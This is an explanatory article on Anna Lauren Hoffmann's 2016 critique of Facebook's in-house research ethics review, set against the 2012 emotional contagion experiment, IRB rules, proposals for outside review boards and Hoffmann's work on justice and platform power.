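# Anna Lauren Hoffmann's 2016 Guardian commentary on Facebook's research ethics review

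## What research review did Facebook announce in 2016, and why?

On 14 June 2016 Facebook, now called Meta, published an account of how its employees review the ethics of the company's research. Anna Lauren Hoffmann responded in a Guardian commentary, where she asked whether this process was itself ethical. Hoffmann was then a postdoctoral scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, working on data, technology, culture and ethics, according to a biography from the think tank New America. She later became an assistant professor at the University of Washington Information School.

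The review process grew out of a 2012 Facebook experiment that provoked a public outcry when the results appeared in 2014. Facebook had changed what hundreds of thousands of people saw on the site to find out whether their own posts would become more or less cheerful. A university would normally have put such a plan before an ethics committee, but Facebook had no legal duty to do so.

### Why the federal rules did not reach Facebook

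In the United States, a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) usually reviews research with people before it starts. According to the introduction to *Regulating Human Research*, its members decide whether the risks to subjects are reasonable and whether subjects have an adequate opportunity to give informed consent. They also keep the institution in line with federal regulations, which takes up much of their attention. The first condition for approval in *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, published in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), is that the study minimizes risks to subjects. A board can approve a study, refuse it, or attach constraints.

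Congress made these boards a requirement for federally funded research in 1974. Hoffmann and a Berkeley colleague, Elaine Sedenberg, tell that history in *Recovering the History of Informed Consent for Data Science and Internet Industry* (Sedenberg and Hoffmann, 2016). In 1979 a national commission set out three principles for research on people in the Belmont Report: respect for persons, beneficence (roughly, doing good and limiting harm) and justice, which concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from it. Researchers put respect for persons into practice mainly through informed consent. They tell people what the study is for and what it might do to them, and people are free to refuse or leave.

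A regulation known as the Common Rule now sets out the duties of IRBs. According to eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), it covers research on human subjects that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, so a company that pays for a study of its own users usually falls outside it. Sedenberg and Hoffmann attribute this gap largely to an older view of industry research, in which firms tested products for profit and had no interest in general knowledge about people. They consider that view outdated because companies now systematically study behavior and publish some of those studies.

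A company's exemption from the Common Rule depends mostly on the source of its research money, not on how mild the research is. The rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge, and its definition of an intervention includes manipulating a person's environment for research purposes. A federally funded team that changed what people read in order to publish a finding about emotion would plausibly meet both definitions.

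Universities are a partial exception. Many have signed agreements with the federal government to send all their research on people to an IRB, whoever funds it, so an academic who works with a company often still needs approval from their own university. This is why Cornell University became important to what happened next, even though it had no part in running Facebook's website.

### The emotional contagion study

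In June 2014 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published the experiment in a paper by Adam Kramer of Facebook's data science team, Cornell professor Jeffrey Hancock, and Jamie Guillory, who had been a Cornell graduate student at the time of the study. Research from 2011 had suggested that friends' happy posts made people feel bad, and Facebook said it wanted to know if this was true.

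*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports that the study ran from 11 to 18 January 2012 and involved 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. The researchers ran two experiments at the same time on the News Feed, the stream of friends' posts that Facebook already filtered and ranked by algorithm. In one, the software held back some posts containing positive words, and in the other, some posts containing negative words. One word from the relevant list was enough for a post to count. Each time a person loaded the feed, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out of that view, depending on the person's user ID. The posts remained on the friends' own pages, and private messages were unaffected.

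Each experiment needed its own control group because positive posts were about twice as common as negative ones (46.8% of posts against 22.4%). Hiding a tenth of the positive posts in a feed therefore removed more posts than hiding a tenth of the negative ones. To match this, an equal share of all posts was hidden at random from each control group's feeds.

The effects were real but tiny. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own updates fell by 0.1 percentage points, about one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When they saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The largest shift was a fiftieth of a standard deviation. People also wrote slightly less when they saw fewer emotional posts. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote 96.7% as many words as their controls.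 The results went against the idea that other people's happiness is depressing, though they rest on word counts, which are only a rough measure of how people feel.

The controversy was mainly about consent. Nobody asked the 689,003 people whether they wanted to take part, or told them afterwards that they had. Kramer and colleagues argued that every user had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's Data Use Policy when opening an account. That argument is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of informed consent, since a person who accepts general terms learns nothing about a particular study and cannot decline it.

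Cornell's IRB did not review the experiment. Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study’s Authorship and Review* (2014), a blog post that collects public statements about the study, reproduces the university's reason: Facebook had conducted the research independently, and Hancock had seen only results and never user data, so he was not "directly engaged in human research". The post also shows that the record was inconsistent. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for PNAS, told one journalist that the authors had reported approval from their university's IRB, on the grounds that the data already existed, whereas Cornell said it had decided that no review was necessary. The published paper also credits all three authors with designing the research, but Cornell described its two researchers' part before the analysis as "initial discussions". Sedenberg and Hoffmann call this a known loophole, in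 which academics avoid their IRB by leaving data collection to a company that has no IRB to answer to.

In July 2014 the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, accepted in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook had not been obliged to follow the Common Rule and that the rule did not bar the authors from using the data. Verma nevertheless called it a matter of concern that the company's practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. The journal did not retract the paper.

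### The first changes, October 2014

Three months later, Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, admitted in *Research at Facebook* that the company had been unprepared for the reaction. He said it should have considered non-experimental methods, had a wider and more senior group review the study, and explained more clearly why and how it did the work.

The new framework gave researchers guidelines on which projects needed an "enhanced" review before starting. These were studies of particular groups, such as people of a certain age, and studies of deeply personal content, such as emotions. Collaborations with academics also needed further review. A panel of senior researchers and staff from the engineering, research, legal, privacy and policy teams would examine such projects, in addition to Facebook's existing privacy review. The company also added research material to its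 training for new engineers and gathered its published academic papers on one website.

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer (2014), in *Facebook Announces New Research Policies*, liked Facebook's commitment to keep publishing but found the review impossible to judge, because Schroepfer had not said whether the panel's members knew any research ethics, when they might waive informed consent, or whether a researcher could appeal a rejection. Meyer was more alarmed by the suggestion that Facebook should have avoided an experiment. Randomized experiments are the best way to establish cause and effect, and they do not always expose people to more risk than observation does. On this view, reviewers should look at the risk a study adds, whatever its method.

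### The process of June 2016

The 2016 account answered some of these questions. Molly Jackman gave it in a post on Facebook's research site, *Research review at Facebook* (2016), and in a longer law review paper with her colleague Lauri Kanerva, *Evolving the IRB*. According to a news summary from the Benton Institute, the publication came amid a flurry of efforts to write ethical standards for corporate research, at a time when Facebook held data on roughly 1.6 billion people.

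All new employees first receive training on the company's privacy and data access policies, and anyone who does research also attends a session on the review program. An employee who wants to run a study must then propose it to a research lead, an expert in the relevant field who is trained in research ethics. Jackman says this applies to all research at Facebook.

Most research at the company concerns ordinary product improvements, and the research lead can expedite approval for these proposals, so in practice one person decides. If a study focuses on a particular group or population, or on a topic that people may consider deeply personal, the lead submits it to extended review. Leads may also submit any other proposal to extended review, and Jackman writes that the company tends to err on the side of doing so.

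Five people carry out the extended review. They are Facebook employees, including experts in law, ethics, communications and policy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *W&L Law Review Publishes First-ever Disclosure of Facebook Internal Review Process*. The company declined to name them. They can consult other specialists inside or outside Facebook about a proposal, and Jackman reports that they often do. The research begins only when the full group agrees that the benefits are clear and that the researchers have dealt with the possible downsides, so a single member can hold up a study.

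Jackman and Kanerva's paper gives four criteria for the decision:

1. The research should promise some improvement for society, for the people who use Facebook, or for Facebook itself.
2. The researchers should have done what they can to minimize harmful consequences, especially where the study involves vulnerable people or sensitive subjects.
3. The research should be consistent with what people expect.
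4. The researchers should have taken suitable precautions to protect people's information.

The first two resemble an IRB's weighing of benefits and risks, although counting an improvement for the company as a benefit is unusual. The third is closest to informed consent, but it differs because reviewers estimate what users would expect and don't have to ask them.

For example, a designer might propose an A/B test, an experiment that shows different versions of a product to different users and compares what they do, to find out whether more people press a green button than a blue one. The research lead could approve the test without involving the five reviewers, because it involves no special population or personal topic. Going by the wording of Jackman's post, the same test would need extended review if the designer wanted to run it only on teenagers, since it would then focus on people of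 a certain age.

Suppose a researcher wants to study people going through a breakup, which Jackman names among the subjects of Facebook's "compassion research" team. That team looks for ways to help people through hard times. The researcher might propose to show some newly single users fewer posts from their former partners and then compare how they use the site with how others do. The topic is deeply personal, so the research lead has to pass the proposal on to the review group. The group could see an obvious benefit if the study led to a tool that spared people some pain. But the change might upset some users or cut them off from news they wanted, and the researchers would be handling a list of people whose relationships had just ended. The group would also consider whether those people would expect Facebook to follow what they did next. The reviewers might ask a psychologist for advice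 or send the researcher back to reduce the risks. Work would start once all five were satisfied.

The emotional contagion study would almost certainly have gone to extended review as well. It is much less clear whether it would have passed, because the criteria leave room for arguments on both sides. The company had a plausible reason for wanting the answer, and a reviewer could have argued that users' feeds were already filtered, which is close to the argument Fiske said the authors had made to the journal. Another reviewer could have replied that nobody expects a filter that selects by mood.

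### Why Facebook did not copy an IRB

Jackman and Kanerva argue that a new design is needed because existing ethical guidelines do not always address the considerations that industry researchers face. They want companies to draw on the values in law and ethics but to build a process that fits the setting of the research, and they say no single model would suit every company. Facebook's version is meant to be flexible, so that staff can revise it as they learn.

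This argument has some merit. A company that constantly tests small changes, such as new buttons, could hardly convene a committee for each one, and a two-track system directs reviewers' time to the studies more likely to carry risk. Some of the support comes from people with no stake in the company. Meyer pointed out that IRBs approve some studies they should stop and block some valuable ones, and feared that companies would adopt an unhealthy system without thinking. Sedenberg and Hoffmann agree that the inherited rules fit modern data analysis badly, but they argue for adapting informed consent rather than giving it up, because it has changed repeatedly over more than a century to suit new kinds of research.

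The Future of Privacy Forum held a discussion of the paper with Ohio State University. The forum's head, Jules Polonetsky, called the paper "a valuable model", according to its *Examining Ethics, Privacy, and Research Reviews*. Sedenberg and Hoffmann, however, citing Hoffmann's Guardian commentary, wrote in September 2016 that it was still an open question whether processes like Facebook's ultimately promote ethics.

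## What is the case against Facebook reviewing its own research?

Hoffmann's Guardian commentary asked whether having a process for discussing ethics means a company is acting ethically. Hoffmann was concerned about transparency, accountability and corporate self-review, in which a company's own employees judge its research. This account is not based on the article's text, so the arguments below come from other writers and from Facebook's published description of its process.

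Reviewers can follow every step of a procedure and still approve a study that wrongs people. Even Meyer (2015), who defends corporate experiments, warned in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion* that group review "isn't ethics magic". How well review works depends largely on who the reviewers are and what happens when they get something wrong.

### Who could refuse a profitable study?

Each of the five people who carried out Facebook's extended review formally had the power to stop a study. But a member who rejected a study that might raise revenue would be refusing their own employer. Jackman does not say who appointed the members, how long they served, or what protected a member who repeatedly rejected studies. The outside experts the group consulted had no vote.

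Libby Bishop, who works on the ethics of research data, criticized the arrangement in 2016 as a conflict of interest. Meyer explains that IRBs exist largely because researchers are poor judges of the risks of their own projects, "not because they're bad people but because they're people". The Common Rule therefore requires each IRB to have at least one member who isn't a scientist and at least one with no other tie to the institution. A year before Facebook published its process, Meyer wrote that this requirement seemed to give IRBs a significant advantage over boards of only company insiders. Meyer also thought a company could bring in outsiders and still protect its confidential information.

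The conflict may matter even more at the first stage, where a single research lead decides whether the five see a proposal. Suppose a team wants to test how many more ads it can put in the News Feed before people close the app. The study doesn't focus on a particular group or on anything deeply personal, so the lead could approve it as ordinary product research. Facebook's criteria for extended review cover sensitive subjects, so they can miss a study that works against users' interests but doesn't involve a sensitive subject.

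It is also unclear what an internal panel would protect. In *What does the Facebook experiment teach us?* (Social Media Collective, 2014), the technology scholar danah boyd argued that Facebook's researchers were not truly independent of its product teams. She wrote that the company would never have let the emotional contagion study go forward or be published if it had foreseen the backlash. That suggests insiders would be fairly good at stopping research that could embarrass the company. The risk of embarrassment is a useful deterrent when a study will become public, but a much weaker one when nobody outside the company will hear about it.

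The usual reply is that universities have similar problems. In the same post, boyd called IRBs an "abysmal mechanism" for handling research ethics, because they exist mainly to protect the university from liability and researchers learn to get past them. *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (2022) adds that these boards are often not independent of the university and may come under improper pressure. According to *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments*, ethics review often becomes box-checking, with questions written for laboratory studies.

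According to Meyer, IRBs make errors in both directions and almost never check whether researchers follow the approved plan. One person often fills both the non-scientist and the outsider seats, and some research suggests that such members are unsure of their role.

These are good reasons not to copy the IRB as it stands, but they do little to justify a panel with no outsiders. If one outside member is too few to make much difference, the obvious remedy is to add more. Meyer notes that most other countries with similar boards require far more than one.

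### What could users find out?

Facebook told the public how a proposal moved through the company and what the reviewers looked for, but it did not name the reviewers. Jackman partly answered Meyer's questions from 2014 by saying that the group had experience in research ethics, but readers could not check this. The company may have had a decent reason to withhold the names, since reviewers of an unpopular study could attract abuse. It could still have said which departments they worked in and whether any reported to someone whose products they were judging.

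Users could learn even less about the group's decisions. Jackman's post gives no count of the proposals the group had considered, changed or refused, and no promise to publish one. Without those figures, an outsider cannot tell a careful panel from one that approves everything. The post also gives people no way to find out whether they had been in a study.

There is some evidence that users care about transparency in experiments on social media. Straub reports in *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats* that nearly 40% of users put it first when judging such experiments, ahead of every other factor, including the purpose of the research and the effect of the intervention.

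Some defenders of the contagion study feared that the outcry would make companies more secretive. In July 2014 Meyer and five other ethicists published *Misjudgements will drive social trials underground* (2014), a column in *Nature* that 28 more people signed. According to BioEdge's summary, it argued that the experiment was no different from Facebook's usual practice. Social Science Space's *On the Ethics of Facebook and Drawing the Right Conclusions* (2014) described publishing the results in an academic journal as the unusual step, and suggested that the company might deserve applause for it. If companies are only punished for publishing, they can keep experimenting and stop publishing. boyd expected Facebook to react roughly like this, and worried that the public would take the silence to mean that the manipulation had ended.

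This is a serious point about how critics should respond to published research, but it is a weaker defence of an opaque review process, because Facebook could have reported how many studies its panel refused without publishing any findings. The threat that companies will keep their research secret also works only because nobody can make them disclose it. That was still broadly true in 2025, when *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* described large teams of company researchers who faced limited outside scrutiny and had no obligation to share their work.

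### Who could appeal or audit?

A researcher whose proposal was rejected might want to appeal, and so might a user who felt harmed by a study. Jackman's account of the 2016 process mentions no appeal for either, although Meyer had asked about appeals by researchers in 2014. A user would also need to know that the study had taken place.

Bishop's second objection was that nobody outside the company audited the process. An audit would be most useful at the first stage, when a research lead could approve a proposal alone. The five reviewers could correct a bad proposal that reached them, but they had no obvious way to notice one that a lead had wrongly approved. An auditor could sample the leads' approvals and count how many should have gone to the reviewers.

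Academic journals provide a partial check. They typically require ethics review before they publish research on people, according to *Exploring Ethics*, an article about digital health companies. This check can be loose, as it was with the contagion study, when the journal's editor and Cornell gave different accounts of what the university had approved. A company that doesn't want to publish can also ignore the requirement.

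The flexibility that Facebook presented as a strength is sensible in a new system, but it also means the company could loosen its criteria whenever they became inconvenient. Jackman's post doesn't mention needing anyone else's agreement to do so.

### Is it enough to weigh costs and benefits?

Bishop also objected that the process weighed harms against benefits and left out people's rights. The contagion study's measured effects were tiny, so a reviewer who considered only harm could reasonably have concluded that a useful finding justified them. Someone who starts from rights would say that the users were entitled to be asked, however small the effect. Facebook's criterion about users' expectations slightly weakens this objection, but Facebook could correctly guess what users expect and still not have their permission.

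Meyer answers that companies affect people without permission all the time, and that we object mainly when they try to measure the effect. In an op-ed, Meyer and Christopher Chabris give the example of a chief executive whose employees are saving too little for retirement. The executive suspects that a letter telling people what colleagues of a similar age save would encourage them to save more. If the executive sent the letter to everyone, probably nobody would be upset, but there would be no way to tell whether it worked, because savings might have changed anyway. Sending it to a random half of the staff would solve that problem, but announcing the experiment beforehand would spoil it, since people would behave differently.

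Meyer argues that if it would be acceptable to send everyone either letter, it should not be outrageous to send each letter to half of them. Meyer uses the term "A/B illusion" for people's tendency to be more suspicious of an A/B test than of a company that imposes one untested version on everybody. Meyer (2015), in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, goes further and says that responsible companies should test their products and policies continually. Outside studies had reached opposite conclusions about whether friends' happy posts or their gloomy ones made people feel worse, and Meyer thinks it would have been irresponsible for Facebook to ignore that dispute when it could find out the truth.

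boyd also began from the fact that Facebook was always choosing what people saw, but drew a more critical lesson. Suppose the company used to show one negative post for every three positive ones, and after the study it showed one for every ten. Users might feel happier. But someone going through a bad time might lose the support of friends who never saw the post. That permanent change would matter far more than a week-long experiment, and yet Facebook made such choices daily with no outside oversight. In a comment under the post, Christian Sandvig observed that people had used "Facebook manipulates the news feed all the time" to excuse the experiment, when it could equally well condemn the platform. A later essay by boyd, *Untangling research and practice*, argues that ethical standards should not differ between research and a company's other practices.

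So the comparison with untested changes is a good reply to people who want fewer experiments but a poor one to people who want better review, and Meyer did not offer it to the second group. When the legal scholar James Grimmelmann worried that readers would take the op-ed as permission to skip ethics boards, Meyer rejected that reading and endorsed reviewing experiments in advance and telling people about them afterwards. The 2014 *Nature* column had likewise said that the Facebook and Cornell researchers should have sought IRB review voluntarily.

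Meyer's defence also covers only experiments that carry low risk, test the company's own practices on the people they affect, and cannot produce valid results without secrecy. Some practices should not be tested at all. Meyer says that if Facebook tried to tilt an election through the News Feed, the right response would be to stop it rather than measure how well it worked.

Somebody has to decide whether a study meets these conditions. Meyer thinks researchers who don't ask their subjects for consent should show their plans to people who are less personally and professionally invested in the study. Facebook's five reviewers would usually have been less invested than the researcher who proposed it, but they still worked for the company that wanted the answer. Meyer's argument for experiments without consent therefore doesn't easily support review by employees alone.

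### Would Ryan Calo's review boards have been better?

Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, had suggested a remedy in *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (2013), before the contagion study became public. The paper starts from the fact that some companies study their customers to make better products, while others do it to take advantage of them. A marketer might, for example, use data to work out when a person trying to avoid junk food is most likely to give in.

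Calo did not want to put companies under the full IRB rules, because they have to work quickly and protect trade secrets. The proposal, which Calo called a thought experiment, has two parts:

1. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, the main US consumer protection agency), the Department of Commerce or industry itself would commission a report on the ethics of consumer research. Interested parties would examine it at a conference on neutral ground, and its principles would then appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, or something equivalent.
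2. Each company that studied consumers on a large scale would set up a small committee of employees with varied training, which would follow rules fixed in advance.

The second part looks much like what Facebook built. Calo's committee would also consist of insiders and fast-track some projects, so it would leave the conflict of interest largely in place. The main improvement is that the company would not write all of its own standards.

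Calo's committee would also sort proposals differently, speeding up projects clearly meant to benefit consumers and flagging those that might exploit them, such as a study of how long moviegoers will sit through commercials before they demand a refund. The experiment with extra advertisements in the News Feed is similar, so the committee would probably examine it, whereas a research lead at Facebook could have approved it alone. Meyer quotes Calo's response to the op-ed, which also draws this distinction. Calo objected that knowing some A/B tests are acceptable isn't enough to know which ones are, and that firms sometimes experiment "to extract rent", meaning to get more money out of people without giving them anything extra. Meyer replied that the op-ed had not addressed who should decide.

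Calo's plan would also help with accountability. Stanford CIS's *Not all creepy* quotes him as saying that Facebook would have fared better with established criteria and a record of when and why it had approved the study. An auditor could inspect such a record. The FTC might also offer companies a safe harbor, or promise of legal protection, if their boards were sufficiently robust and transparent. Facebook had no comparable reward for opening its process to inspection.

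boyd proposed a board with a much wider remit. It would include scholars and users, and it would see every proprietary algorithm that could affect people, whether or not the company called its work research. Employees would have a way to report ethical concerns without going to the press. This deals with self-review more directly than Calo's plan does, and it would cover the untested product changes that worried Meyer. It would also be far more intrusive, and boyd doubted that most companies would agree to it voluntarily. Calo's safe harbor would at least give them a reason to accept some scrutiny, though Calo expected companies to find plenty of ways to game the system.

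## How does the commentary connect to Hoffmann's academic work?

Calo and boyd were mainly concerned with who should review a company's research, while Hoffmann's academic work deals more with what reviewers should look for. In *Recasting Justice for Internet and Online Industry Research Ethics* (2017), Hoffmann and Jonas argue that companies have additional obligations to the users who already suffer most on their platforms.

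Like the Guardian commentary, this book chapter is about the ethics of research that companies do on their own users. It doesn't cite Jackman and Kanerva's paper, so it is not a direct reply to Facebook's 2016 process. Hoffmann was already working on related questions. The University of Washington Information School lists talks by her on the foundations of informed consent in 2015 and on the ethics of online experimentation in 2016.

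### What justice has meant in research

The Belmont Report made justice one of its three principles, but Hoffmann and Jonas think writers on internet research have neglected it. After the emotional contagion study, two journals ran special issues on industry research. The articles covered privacy, consent and autonomy, but none dealt explicitly with justice.

In US research policy, justice primarily means protecting people who are easy to pressure or deceive. Their consent may not be enough to keep them safe, so a review board has to check that researchers aren't exploiting them.

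Justice also means distributing burdens and benefits fairly. The Belmont Report warns researchers not to rely too heavily on groups that are unlikely to benefit from the results. If poor patients test a drug that only rich patients will be able to afford, the study is unfair even if everyone in it consented.

In the 1980s, activists added a demand for inclusion. People with AIDS wanted to join trials of drugs that might help them. Women's health advocates objected to rules that kept any woman who could become pregnant out of drug trials. The rules were meant to protect women, but many drugs then reached the market without adequate testing in women, who took the risks as patients instead.

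Hoffmann and Jonas argue that people have also used research ethics to demand more research on behalf of groups that scientists had ignored. This history complicates a common defence of corporate experiments, that traditional research ethics is overprotective and would hold back useful work.

They also draw on feminist critics who found this too narrow. Susan Sherwin complained that the Belmont Report mentions social injustice but treats it mostly as a problem of some groups being too easy for researchers to reach. A better consent form would not help much with the injustice. Another writer they cite gives the example of prisons, where it may be necessary to improve conditions before letting prisoners take part in research. In this example, the ethics of a study include the place where it happens.

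### Users who are already in the pool

University researchers have to recruit subjects, and a review board can ask why they chose prisoners or students. Facebook's researchers don't, because people in effect join the subject pool when they open an account. Hoffmann and Jonas describe these users as "captive subjects", since the company records what they do before a researcher has thought of a question.

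Research on a site's users still raises some questions about selection. If people with certain disabilities can't use a site, its research leaves them out too. A legal-name rule can keep away transgender people and survivors of domestic violence. The users of any one network also differ from the wider population, so findings about them may not apply to everyone else. But a board that asked only about recruitment would find little to object to in an ordinary A/B test of a site's existing users.

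### Do the people who bear the risk also benefit?

Fair distribution looks like an easier standard for a company to meet. Meyer argues that A/B tests have a "tight fit" between the people who bear a small risk and those who stand to benefit from the results. If Facebook tests a change to the News Feed, learns that it makes people miserable and drops it, the same users benefit. Meyer adds that a company that imposes one version without testing it is more likely to be exploiting its power than one that runs a test.

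Hoffmann and Jonas answer that this counts burdens and benefits narrowly, because it plays down the commercial side of the research. The company also gains from the data its users produce, and users have little power over what it does with that data. It can exploit people whether or not it runs experiments. Some critics go further and call such arrangements "data colonialism", but the chapter's argument depends only on the milder claim that people who own and run platforms have power over people who use them.

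In their op-ed *Please, Corporations, Experiment on Us*, Meyer and Chabris don't deny this imbalance. On their account, the A/B illusion makes people notice it only in experiments. That is a good reason not to single out experiments for blame, but it doesn't make them fair.

The match between those who bear the risk and those who benefit also depends on what the company does afterwards. Suppose Facebook found that a gloomier feed kept people on the site for longer. The users who bore the risk would benefit only if the company rejected that feed and gave up the extra time. If it adopted the feed, the company and its advertisers would gain, and users would be worse off than before the test. A reviewer can't know in advance which will happen, so it would be worth asking the company to promise how it will use the results.

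### Harassment as a cost of producing data

Meyer also treats users as one group, while Hoffmann and Jonas's central claim is that they are not. Harassment and abuse on social networks systematically affect women and people of color, so these groups bear a greater social and emotional burden in generating, by taking part, the data that companies' research depends on.

A platform's design can make abuse more harmful. Abusive posts spread quickly, and copies may survive after someone deletes the original. Platforms also rely on users to report one another, which leaves much of the work to the targets of abuse and lets harassers misuse the reporting system against them. In Gamergate, a campaign of misogynist harassment, participants exploited reporting buttons and algorithms to target particular people. Addison Rose Vincent, a transfeminine and genderqueer user of the dating app Tinder, described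 receiving an unusual number of reports and blocks, and attributed them to other users' reactions to that identity.

Schoenebeck, Haimson and Nakamura (2020), in *Drawing from justice theories to support targets of online harassment*, make the related criticism that most content moderation in the United States punishes the offender, by removing posts or banning accounts, and leaves the target out of the process. The researchers surveyed 573 people about other ways to support targets.

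Hoffmann and Jonas point out that people who eventually leave because of abuse lose access to the product, while the research continues to marginalize them. The people studied are therefore not always the people who benefit, because someone who has left can't enjoy the improvements that their data helped to produce.

The chapter is a philosophical argument, however, and doesn't measure these burdens. It relies on other scholars, such as the legal scholar Danielle Citron, for evidence that harassment affects some groups more than others. That evidence is enough to show that a problem exists, but a reviewer comparing the burdens of two studies would need figures.

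### Could a review board apply this duty?

Hoffmann and Jonas conclude that researchers must avoid repeating or worsening existing injustices, give priority to the needs and safety of vulnerable users, and attend to the conditions that cause injustice. They present these as duties of research ethics, rather than things a company might do out of goodwill.

Suppose a team at Facebook wants people to talk to each other more, so it proposes to show public posts to more strangers and count the replies. Most people in the test get a few more friendly comments, but women who write about politics get a lot more abuse. Under the 2016 process, a research lead could plausibly have approved this test without consulting anyone else. Yet the harm would not show up in the average result, because it would fall on a particular group.

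A review board could ask the team to find out which users already receive the most abuse, report those users' results separately, and stop the test if the abuse rose above a level fixed in advance. It could also tell the team to leave those users out, but that would repeat the mistake of the old drug trials, since Facebook might then launch the change without knowing how it affects the people most at risk.

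The duty to deal with underlying conditions is much harder to apply. Hoffmann and Jonas write that justice in this field must bring about wider social and political change, but no board could sensibly reject a test of a button because it did too little about sexism. A board usually considers one proposal at a time, and the researchers who submit it may have no control over the company's reporting tools or its rules on names. Even IRBs have a narrower job, because under the federal criteria for approval they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks.

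The chapter also leaves open what researchers should do when vulnerable people disagree. Some feminist activists want easier ways to get harassers punished, while others expect harassers to use the same tools against them. A researcher who wanted to put vulnerable users first would have to decide whose judgment to follow.

So the full duty is too broad to be a test for approving individual studies. It makes more sense as a duty of the company, which can change the product and decide how much of its research budget goes to reducing abuse. Reviewers could record harms that keep turning up in proposals and report them to people who can fix them. In serious cases they could also block research, as a board that can't reform a prison can still keep researchers out until someone else does. Facebook's reviewers had the power to refuse a study too, but refusing one because of how their employer ran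 the rest of the site would have taken unusual independence.

### What Facebook meant by sharing and privacy

Hoffmann had also spent years studying how Facebook's leaders talked about values. She and several colleagues built the Zuckerberg Files, an archive of the public statements of Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder and chief executive. Carson reports in *The Privacy Advisor Podcast* that they thought of it over drinks at a conference, while lamenting that Facebook could see far more of its users than they could see of the company.

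Hoffmann (2014), in *Reckoning with a Decade of Breaking Things*, used the archive to examine what Zuckerberg meant by familiar words such as "sharing" and "privacy". She published the essay on 30 June 2014, the same month as the contagion study, though it doesn't discuss that experiment. Hoffmann argues that Zuckerberg used "sharing", a word people ordinarily apply to food, grief and jokes, to mean little more than information passing between users and to other companies. In her reading, he treated privacy as control over who could see a post, which was useful mainly because people who felt in control would post more.

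One of Hoffmann's examples comes from 2010, when Facebook made some previously private information public. Elliot Schrage, a Facebook vice president, told users, "if you're not comfortable sharing, don't". Hoffmann replies that people had been comfortable sharing certain things with a limited audience, which Facebook then changed.

Hoffmann calls this attitude contempt, by which she means a company's failure to take account of people who ought to count. A company can show contempt in this sense even if no one there hates its users, as when its sign-up page asks for a person's gender and offers only "male" and "female".

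The essay ends with a warning to researchers in universities and companies. A sociologist had described Facebook data as "natural", and Hoffmann thought this irresponsible. People on the site can choose only from the options Facebook gives them, so the company helps to produce the behavior that researchers then study.

Her account also suggests a problem with one of Facebook's 2016 criteria, that research should be consistent with what people expect. Hoffmann describes a company that repeatedly upset its users' expectations and then took a small step back after complaints. After ten years of this, users may not expect much. A reviewer could then correctly decide that an intrusive study was consistent with their expectations, so the criterion would protect users less the worse the company had treated them.

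This kind of close reading can show how a chief executive wants people to think about privacy, but not whether people came to think that way. The case that Facebook's language had an effect is stronger where the company turned that language into a rule and enforced it.

### The real-names study

Facebook told people to use their "authentic identities". Haimson and Hoffmann (2016), in *Constructing and enforcing "authentic" identity online*, studied the site's documentation and Zuckerberg's statements to find out what this meant in practice. The paper appeared on 10 June 2016, four days before Facebook published its account of how it reviews research.

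Facebook had deactivated many accounts belonging to transgender people, drag queens, Native Americans, abuse survivors and others. Haimson and Hoffmann find this paradoxical because the company demanded authenticity while preventing some people from presenting themselves authentically. They conclude that Facebook had positioned itself as a kind of official registrar of identities.

According to Hoffmann's earlier essay, Zuckerberg wanted real names because he believed that limiting each person to one account and one identity would create the trust people needed to share information. That may have worked well for most users, but someone hiding from a violent former partner might be safe only under another name. Hoffmann and Jonas later cited the study as evidence that a general rule can do the most harm to people who are already vulnerable.

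### Would a chief ethics officer help?

In a 2017 Slate article, "Facebook doesn't need a Chief Ethics Officer", Hoffmann disagreed with Don Heider of the Center for Digital Ethics and Policy, who had called on Facebook and other social media companies to appoint chief ethicists. A chief ethicist's job could include noticing people the company might otherwise overlook.

The Center for Digital Ethics and Policy's *Facebook is a media company, but what's a media company?* (2018) reports two of her objections. The first is that the proposal treats Silicon Valley as if everyone there thought alike, overlooking employees who already object to what their companies do and outside advocates working on the same problems. The second is that it is naive to expect an internal process to withstand the commercial and political forces that favor the status quo.

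The objection about outside pressure applies equally to corporate self-review. Five reviewers may be harder to ignore than one officer, but they still work for the company. Harvard Business Review's *The Ethical Dilemma at the Heart of Big Tech Companies* (2019) describes this pressure on "ethics owners", the staff responsible for ethics at technology companies. Outside critics want them to challenge the core of the business, while the company wants predictable results that help its profits. As a result, "moral victories can look like punishment while ethically questionable products earn big bonuses".

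The point about dissenters is less decisive. An ethics officer could give unhappy employees somebody to go to, and boyd's proposed board included a similar channel. But Hoffmann objected to treating an ethics team as "a panacea for all possible ethical problems", which doesn't rule out an officer with a more modest job.

### Statements about ethical AI

By then, technology companies and their critics were also publishing principles for artificial intelligence. In *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019), Greene, Hoffmann and Stark examined seven sets of public statements from December 2015 to May 2018, from groups including OpenAI, the police equipment company Axon, and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members included Facebook. Greene labeled passages by theme, and Hoffmann and Stark reviewed the themes and looked for differences between the statements.

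The statements called for careful design but never for the same scrutiny of business decisions. Most treated the spread of AI as inevitable, so they discussed how to build a system well and not whether to build it. The Toronto Declaration, which human rights groups helped write, came closest to an exception. It said companies should consider not deploying a system if the risk of violating people's rights was too high.

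Greene and colleagues also found that organizations cited consulting many people, most of them experts, as one reason their work was ethical. The organizations didn't necessarily commit to acting on the advice. Axon's chief executive said that its ethics board could not veto the company's plans.

The Guardian commentary raises a similar question about whether having a process for discussing ethics amounts to acting ethically. Facebook's research review had more formal power than Axon's board, since a single member could hold up a study. But like the AI statements, it did not cover the business decisions behind the work, because reviewers judged only the research proposal.

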